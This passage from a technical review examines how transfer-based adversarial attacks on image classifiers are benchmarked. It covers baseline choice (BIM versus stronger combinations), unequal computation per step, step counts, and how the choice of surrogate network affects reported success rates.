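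Targeted attacks offer a partial check, because a model that misclassifies a clean image will rarely assign it to the attacker's class by chance. Wang and colleagues tested nine targeted attacks based on input transformations. Against the adversarially trained model, eight of them produced the intended class on at most 0.2% of images, although some of the same methods scored between 44% and 51% when any wrong answer counted. This is what one would expect if the untargeted scores consisted mostly of clean errors, but it doesn't prove that they do, because targeted attacks are also much harder.

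The randomised smoothing defence, which adds noise to the image before classifying it, shows a similar pattern, with 26.2% for BIM and 27.4% for MI-FGSM. Leaving out both columns lowers BIM's average from 21.7% to 19.4% and raises GRA's from 65.4% to 69.2%, so the ratio of GRA's average to BIM's rises from 3.0 to about 3.6. Counting clean errors therefore understates the relative differences between attacks. However, comparing with BIM instead of a stronger attack exaggerates progress.

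Dong and colleagues excluded clean errors, and BIM averaged only 7.0% success on their adversarially trained networks.

### Gains that disappear against a stronger control

Li and colleagues tested whether improvements over BIM remain when the baseline is better. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, uses 5,000 images that every target model classified correctly. They ran each attack for 100 steps of 1/255 at a budget of 8/255, using ten surrogates.

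They first searched for the best combination of existing improvements to BIM. The one they found adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the result, and uses a form of momentum. Like BIM, it computes only one gradient per step.

They then added feature losses to both BIM and this stronger attack. The table shows their accuracy figures converted to success rates and averaged over all ten surrogates.

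| Loss | On BIM | On the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.4% | 57.6% |
| FIA | 19.9% | 45.9% |
| ILA++ | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| NAA | 27.4% | 57.4% |

NAA more than tripled the success rate when added to BIM, but it made no difference when added to the stronger attack, and FIA lowered that attack's success rate. The stronger attack with ordinary cross-entropy loss is twice as effective as NAA with BIM, the combination that someone would choose from the BIM results in the first column alone. ILA++, another feature-based method, refines an adversarial image made by a different attack.

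NAA does improve BIM, but random transformations and momentum evidently provide the same benefit at least as well. The settings that Li and colleagues chose may also have affected the results, although they tuned each method on a separate set of 500 images.

Adding more components didn't always help. The choice between three forms of momentum changed the average by less than 0.1 points. Adding scaled copies of the image to the best combination lowered success by 0.7 points, and adding Admix lowered it by 1.7, although both methods had improved simpler attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that the combined transformations distort the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training data.

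### Unequal work per step

Papers usually give the new attack and BIM the same number of steps, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. The version of variance tuning that Li and colleagues tested computes 20 gradients per step, so over ten steps it computes 200, while BIM computes ten.

Running BIM for 200 steps would equalise the total number of gradients, but it wouldn't be a good control because extra steps don't reliably improve BIM's transfer. Li and colleagues instead matched the number of gradients in each step. Their control averaged the gradients of randomly altered copies of the image and otherwise ran as usual. They built such controls for three attacks: variance tuning; IR, which penalises interactions between parts of the change; and TAIG, which averages gradients along a path to the image.

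Each of the three simple controls outperformed the attack it was paired with. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging over altered copies may have been the most effective part of these methods, rather than the features their inventors emphasised. The result also weakens one argument for the interaction account of transfer, which relied partly on the improvement from an interaction penalty. If averaging alone achieves as much, that improvement is weak evidence about interactions.

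The 2026 benchmark ran all its untargeted attacks for ten steps, however many gradients each step required, so some attacks used more computation than others. Some of GRA's lead over MI-FGSM may therefore come from averaging gradients over more images. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that papers report how much computation an attack uses.

In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on models the attacker can't inspect, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) propose comparing attacks by running time. They argue that an attacker wants the highest success rate possible in a given time, however many steps it takes. In their targeted tests, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with diverse inputs, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But it ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks had equal time.

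A paper can report both running time and the number of gradients computed. Time is the more realistic measure for an attacker, but it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Counting gradients is easier to reproduce and better suited to isolating the effect of a component, although it ignores other computation.

The review also shows that a comparison can be unfair when one attack gets more information, not just when it gets more computation. One published attack used four surrogates to guide its queries to the target, while its control, Square Attack, had none. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the control. Suya and colleagues then gave the control the same four surrogates. The control first tried adversarial images made on the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only where those images failed. Its average fell to 117 queries.

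### Ten steps, or several hundred

The ten-step convention is a poor fit for targeted attacks because pushing an image towards one particular class usually takes many more steps than pushing it away from the correct one. Dong and colleagues used 20 or 40 steps for their targeted entry in the 2017 contest, and Wang and colleagues used 300 in their targeted tests.

Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet for longer than the usual 40 steps, and most of the attacks improved. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to almost 80%. Even with the extra steps, it took less time than an Admix-based attack needed for 40. Comparing the two at the same early step would have missed MIDI-FGSM's main advantage.

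The attacker can't tell from the surrogate alone when to stop. In the same tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, even though the surrogate's loss was still rising. The best number of steps therefore depends on the attack and the target, so a fixed T can favour either the new attack or the control.

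One solution is to choose the number of steps, T, for each attack on one set of images and models, then test every attack on new ones. Another is to plot success against T, which shows whether the ranking of the attacks changes. The plot is especially useful for BIM, because its transfer success can fall as T rises.

Differences between attacks can also be hard to see when the test is easy. Suya and colleagues found that most attacks succeed nearly every time on standard models at a large enough budget, but that the best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart against an adversarially trained network.

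### The choice of surrogate

A component can raise an attack's success rate with one surrogate and lower it with another. LinBP, which passes gradients backwards through some of the network's nonlinear functions as if they were linear, is an extreme case. When Li and colleagues added it to their stronger attack, the success rate rose from 66% to 81% with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate but fell from 47% to 10% with EfficientNetV2-M, although both are convolutional networks.

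The choice of surrogate can also reverse the ranking of two new attacks. When each was combined with BIM, FIA did slightly better than NAA with two common surrogates, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. NAA did better with the other eight, in some cases by a wide margin. With ConvNeXt-B, NAA succeeded on 36% of images and FIA on 20%.

Older convolutional networks were often not the best models for making adversarial images. Using the stronger attack with SGM, Li and colleagues found that images made on a vision transformer fooled the other networks 71% of the time, compared with 68% for those made on a ResNet-50. Tests that use only ResNet and Inception models may still measure a component's effect correctly for those networks, but they can't establish that an attack is the best one.

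Naming the network may not be enough to make BIM results comparable across papers. Three transformers in the study by Li and colleagues shared one architecture but were trained differently, and the adversarial images made on them transferred very differently. Wang and colleagues warn that torchvision, a widely used software library, now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes those models more robust. Two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may therefore use different models, in which case a BIM result copied from one can't serve as the control in the other.

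### Reasons to keep BIM

No single baseline has replaced BIM across the benchmarks. Jin and colleagues use BIM as their reference point. Wang and colleagues build most new components on MI-FGSM and recommend comparing attacks mainly with others of the same type. Li and colleagues report results on BIM but also argue for the stronger combination. Suya and colleagues want the baseline to be the best attack that could run with the same knowledge and resources.

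A stronger control is better for deciding which attack to use, but it can make a component's effect harder to interpret. Li and colleagues recommend a combination of four random alterations and momentum. If a new component fails to improve this combination, it may be useless, duplicate one of the five parts, or interfere with one of them. BIM has none of these parts, so a gain over BIM with the same amount of computation shows that the component can help by itself. BIM's lack of randomness also makes its results easier to reproduce.

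Using both BIM and a stronger attack as controls distinguishes cases that either alone would confuse. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM raised BIM's success rate from 12% to 27% and the stronger attack's from 64% to 68%, so most of its benefit overlaps with that of existing methods, but some is new. NAA also improved on BIM, but on average it added nothing to the stronger attack.
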